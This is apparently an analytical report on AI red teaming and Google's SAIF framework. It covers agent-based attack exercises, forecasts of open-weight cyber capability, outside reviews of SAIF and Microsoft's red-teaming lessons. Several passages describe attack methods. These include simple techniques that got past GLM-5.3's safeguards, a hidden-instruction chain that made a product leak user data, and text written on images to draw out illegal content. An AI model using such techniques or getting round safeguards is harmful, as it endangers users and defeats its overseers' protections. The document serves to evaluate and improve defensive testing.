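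Red and blue teams therefore need to compare how long the attack and the response took, as well as whether the attack was detected. Suppose an agent reaches a company's customer records in four minutes and an analyst opens the alert after fifteen. A comparison that only sorted attacks into detected and missed would count this as a success for the blue team, although the agent had already taken the records.

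Fabian advises red teams to build an attacking agent module by module. A team might automate reconnaissance in one exercise and movement between computers in another, keeping each module. It could then connect the modules through a coordinating program to simulate a whole attack by an agent. He thinks a handful of exercises would be enough to produce a robust system.

Building the agent in stages is sensible because people can check each module before it acts as part of a larger system. The finished agent could also repeat an attack after every change to the defences, which would take people a long time. But Fabian doesn't explain how to make an agent follow the rules of engagement. Agents' unpredictability deters careful attackers, and it should worry red teams too, because an agent that strayed into real customer accounts would do the harm that Google runs exercises to prevent.

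### The open-weight forecast

Fabian also gave defenders a rough timetable for when open-weight models would match the cybersecurity capabilities of August 2026's frontier models. He expected this within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. Attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models because anyone can download and modify their parameters. By early December 2026, these models were close on some tests but well behind on others.

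The forecast fitted the evidence at the time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had recently found, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that the leading open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Within days of Fabian's post, the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) launched GLM-5.3. The model reportedly beat two leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of finding software vulnerabilities but did less well on other security tests (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks on software by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and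 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

GLM-5.3 is further behind on broader tests. It scored 160 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several cybersecurity tests, below two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165), as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. On this measure, an open model hadn't caught up with April's frontier models, let alone August's, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Barry gives the size of the gap in the title of *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was still the best result Irregular had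 recorded for an open model.

In November, another open model, from DeepSeek, came much closer. It completed an average of 73% of the tasks when the testing company Vals had models attack simulated company networks. Daybreak, a cybersecurity model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, completed 81%, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026). An attack with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3 in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

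If the gap remains six to seven months, open models will reach the August level in February or March 2027, at the early end of Fabian's range. They will probably still trail the best closed models, which have improved since August. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available in August, never solved it.

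It is hard to tell from these results how much danger a particular company faces. For example, the simulated networks in AISI's earlier comparison had no active defenders, so the scores are little evidence of whether a blue team would have stopped the attack. An exercise with a red team's own agent could test that directly. Criminals may also be slow to use the strongest models. K-News, citing WIRED, reports that they often choose older models because these are cheaper and easier to use.

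## What have outsiders made of SAIF and of Google's testing?

Outsiders began commenting on SAIF soon after Google announced it in June 2023, when they had little more than six broad elements to judge. Sounil Yu, chief information security officer at JupiterOne, called SAIF "a great start" and noted that some of its principles were already in established security standards. He wanted existing security controls linked to the ones that AI specifically needs, and thought companies would adopt SAIF faster if they could adapt tools they already had. Piyush Pandey, chief executive of Pathlock, said somebody would have to define the controls before organisations could use SAIF. Joe Murphy of DeepBrain AI compared SAIF with Microsoft's recently published blueprint for AI governance, and thought SAIF addressed only a small part of what the blueprint did.

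Google's later risk map and list of controls went a long way towards answering Yu, since the list puts AI-specific measures beside ordinary ones.

The list addressed only half of Pandey's point. He had compared AI security with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American accounting law that made companies introduce controls on their financial processes. An industry of auditors, consultants and software firms grew up to test those controls. SAIF now has defined controls but no equivalent of the auditors, so nobody checks the answers an organisation gives about itself in Google's questionnaire.

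Murphy's comparison still holds, though it is hardly a criticism. Microsoft wrote its blueprint for governments and proposed new laws in it, while SAIF is still security guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

### Reviews by the makers of other frameworks

The more detailed assessments of SAIF come mostly from people presenting their own frameworks. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) compares Cisco's new framework with existing ones on seven points, such as whether they cover the supply chain. It rates the guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google as a single group, which gets "partial" on six points and "no" on the seventh, while Cisco's framework gets "yes" on all seven.

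The written review is more useful than these marks. Chang and colleagues credit the AI companies with practical insights that academic research can't fully capture, because the companies run AI systems at scale. They single out the companies' red teaming, refined over several rounds of deployment, as a model for others. They also find that the guidelines are often tailored to particular products and barely cover systems with several agents, and that much of the method behind them is secret or described only in outline. They describe SAIF itself only briefly, so it is hard to tell how much of the praise or criticism applies to it.

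In May 2026, *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) judged SAIF more harshly, giving its main limitation as "Vendor-specific" and describing it as guidance "tied to proprietary infrastructure". The paper offers no argument for this criticism, which is mostly wrong. An organisation can follow the steps in Google's 2023 guide without using a Google product, and Google has given the risk map to CoSAI, whose members include some of its competitors.

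The charge does fit the Google Cloud paper by Curry and Beanish, which matches the controls with services that Google sells. A company that uses another cloud provider would have to find equivalent services, but it could still use the controls themselves. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, for example, list SAIF as a source for the design of controls in their own method, which they tried on a chatbot built with Meta's Llama model.

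In that small trial, they ran 50 hostile prompts three times each. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they improved the chatbot's defences, but they don't mention adapting the prompts to the new defences. The Gemini study showed how misleading results can be without that step, so 15% may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Coverage of agents

Cisco's complaint about agents is partly out of date, because its description of SAIF omits SAIF 2.0, which had extended the framework to agents two months earlier.

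Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) did consider the new version in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. They work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and they too were presenting their own framework. In a comparison table, they rate SAIF 2.0 together with Google's wider approach to secure agents. They call the coverage of agents "strong" because SAIF 2.0 has principles specifically for agents. They list the weakness as "High-level; few concrete test harnesses / metrics". A test harness is software that runs a set of tests and records the results, so developers can repeat the tests after each change.

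Under testing, Khoo and colleagues credit Google only with an emphasis on monitoring what agents plan and do, and they don't mention red teaming anywhere in Google's column. Red teaming is on Google's full list of controls, but the omission is understandable given the SAIF 2.0 principles, and Google's questionnaire on agents also contains little about testing. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet evaluated their own framework empirically.

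Fabian also co-wrote a 2025 paper that proposed six ways to design agents with provable resistance to prompt injection. Khoo and colleagues include it among technical proposals that they consider either too narrow or too broad for organisations to put into practice easily.

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026), Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty scored 16 frameworks against threats to systems in which several agents work together. They used generative AI to list about 1,700 possible threats. A certified specialist reviewed the results, which the researchers organised into 193 main threats. They scored each framework against each threat on a three-point scale. The best, from the security foundation OWASP, scored 65.3%. An entry called "Google SecAI", which is probably SAIF, scored 44.0%.

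These percentages look like average marks out of three. If the lowest mark is one, as the paper's other figures suggest, a framework that covered none of the threats would still score 33%, so 44% is a poor result. The low score is unsurprising, because Nguyen and colleagues told the AI to look for threats that differ from those facing a single model, and Google first wrote SAIF with single models in mind. The result supports Cisco's narrower point that there is little guidance on groups of agents, but it is weak evidence of how well SAIF covers a company with one chatbot.

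None of these reviews measured what happens to organisations that adopt SAIF. A limited search for assessments of the framework found no study of whether adopting it reduces security incidents.

### Outside checks on security

Cisco's criticism of undisclosed methods is the one that best fits Google's red team, since Google publishes so little about the results of its exercises. A company with good reasons for secrecy could still let an independent auditor examine its work. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for commitments to such audits.

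They graded Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, not SAIF, along with similar documents from 11 other companies. The Frontier Safety Framework describes how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. It overlaps with SAIF in places, since both deal with the theft of models.

Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the document doesn't mention a matter, and 25% means the document covers it partially and in little detail. Google DeepMind scored 20% overall, which put it fifth of the 12 companies, just above the median of 18%. The table shows its scores on the criteria closest to testing and verification. "Security measures" here are measures against model theft, and "safeguards" are measures against misuse.

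| What the document should contain | Google DeepMind | Best of the 12 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Precise security measures | 25% | 90% |
| Proof that the security measures are sufficient | 25% | 50% |
| Third-party checks of the security measures | 0% | 25% |
| Precise safeguards | 50% | 50% |
| Proof that the safeguards are sufficient | 25% | 25% |
| Third-party checks of the safeguards | 0% | 25% |
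| Involvement of external auditors | 10% | 90% |

Google DeepMind scored 25% for proof of security because it tests its measures, but it doesn't show in advance that they will be enough. No company did well on third-party checks.

These grades cover only what companies put in writing, and a company may do more than it promises. The score of 0% shows that Google made no commitment in this document that anyone could hold it to, though outsiders may still have checked its security. SaferAI also declares an interest, having helped the company G42 write the framework that came third.

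Stelling and colleagues also record a change in what Google DeepMind says about red teaming. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company promised to use red teaming and updated analyses of possible threats to revise the safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. In version 3.0, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Google DeepMind may still use red teaming for this purpose but no longer promises to. Google used similarly loose wording, "can also", when it introduced red team exercises in 2023.

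### The charge of security theatre

Some critics doubt whether red teaming deserves the trust that companies and governments place in it. For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (January 2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied six publicly reported exercises on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and surveyed 104 research papers. Google's AI Red Team was not among the six cases.

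Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what the testers should report. Companies published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and none gave the full cost. Testers found problems in every exercise, but no company withheld its model as a result. Feffer and colleagues accepted that red teaming had uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss, and that companies might be using it effectively in private. They objected to presenting such a vague practice as an answer to every risk, which they thought came close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer.

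Fabian's definition addresses part of this. The paper lists questions that a red team should be able to answer, including planning questions such as which adversary the team is considering, what would count as success, and whether the team's resources realistically match the adversary's. A team that plays a specific attacker with a specific goal has to settle the first two before it starts, and Google's practice of keeping to the attacker's profile addresses the third.

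A fixed goal also helps with a problem that Feffer and colleagues found in looser exercises. Testers with broad instructions and little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A tester who has to steal a particular file can't do that. However, a narrow goal leaves more untested. Feffer and colleagues want reports to identify important risks that the team knowingly left out, but Google doesn't publish such a list.

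The definition also steers the work towards harms that few people would dispute. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms almost everyone wants to prevent, such as leaks of private data. Most of the attacks that Fabian and Crisp describe, including model theft and training data extraction, belong in the second group, where it is easier to judge whether an attack succeeded.

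Google defines red teaming clearly, but others may use the term differently. Even Google DeepMind's researchers used it more loosely in their Gemini study than Fabian does. A customer who reads that a product has been red teamed still has to ask what testing the company did.

The definition doesn't improve reporting either. The list also includes questions about what the exercise cost, how well it succeeded, who has to fix the weaknesses and how anyone will know the repairs work. Google probably answers many of these internally, and Fabian has described who receives the team's report, but outsiders get few of the answers. Feffer and colleagues note that publishing costs is safer than publishing examples of harmful behaviour and would help others plan exercises.

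Internal testing also involves a conflict of interest, which no definition can remove. Feffer and colleagues argue that an internal team may never recommend a step as drastic as blocking a release, while an external team may be willing to recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. They suggest combining insiders and outsiders and requiring companies to disclose what the team recommended. Google pays outside researchers who report attacks, and they have less reason to be tactful, but Google still makes the final decision.

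### Microsoft's experience

The best outside support for Fabian's practical conclusions comes from Microsoft, a competitor. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's AI red team has learned. Microsoft also has an interest in making its testing look good, but its team worked on different products, so its agreement with Fabian is some evidence for his conclusions.

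Like Fabian, Bullwinkel and colleagues think red teams should attack whole systems. In one operation, their team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of a product's internal functions. It then used a hidden instruction to make the product write a script that ran those functions, and finally ran the script to extract private user data.

They also found that ordinary flaws still matter. One AI product for processing video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to exploit the flaw and reach internal systems. The developers used ordinary fixes, updating the software and isolating it from the network. Fabian and Crisp had likewise expected most attacks on AI systems to be ordinary.

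The two teams differ somewhat over how sophisticated an attack needs to be. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that real attackers seldom bother with calculations like those behind the altered photographs in Fabian and Crisp's examples. To make an image model produce illegal content, their team wrote the malicious instructions on top of a picture. The model often complied, although it usually refused the same request as text. If attackers act economically, as Fabian assumes, red teams should usually try the simpler method first.

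A larger difference is in what counts as red teaming. Microsoft's team sometimes plays people who mean no harm. It has posed as a user in distress to see whether a chatbot's replies might make things worse. It has also asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying their sex, running each prompt 50 times to look for stereotypes. Neither exercise has an attacker, so neither fits Fabian's definition. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked to obtain it.

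Google also works on harmful content, so the difference is partly one of labels. But the labels affect what a team looks for, and a team that always starts with an adversary may overlook failures that can happen without one. Microsoft's wider definition also leaves a gap, because none of the company's eight lessons is about whether defenders notice an attack, which is one of the main things Fabian wants an exercise to test.

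Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasize automation more than Fabian and Crisp did in 2023. They say Microsoft had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it built PyRIT, a tool that generates attacks and scores the responses. People still choose the risks, design attacks on whole systems and judge difficult answers. Microsoft has released PyRIT publicly, so outsiders can examine and reuse part of Microsoft's method.

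Microsoft has also published more about its exercises than Google has. By October 2024, its team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The paper describes five cases, giving the type of attacker, the steps, the weakness and the possible harm for each. It omits overall success rates and typical repair times, so readers can't tell how much safer the products became. Still, Google could publish a similar account of its exercises without naming the products or revealing flaws it has yet to fix.
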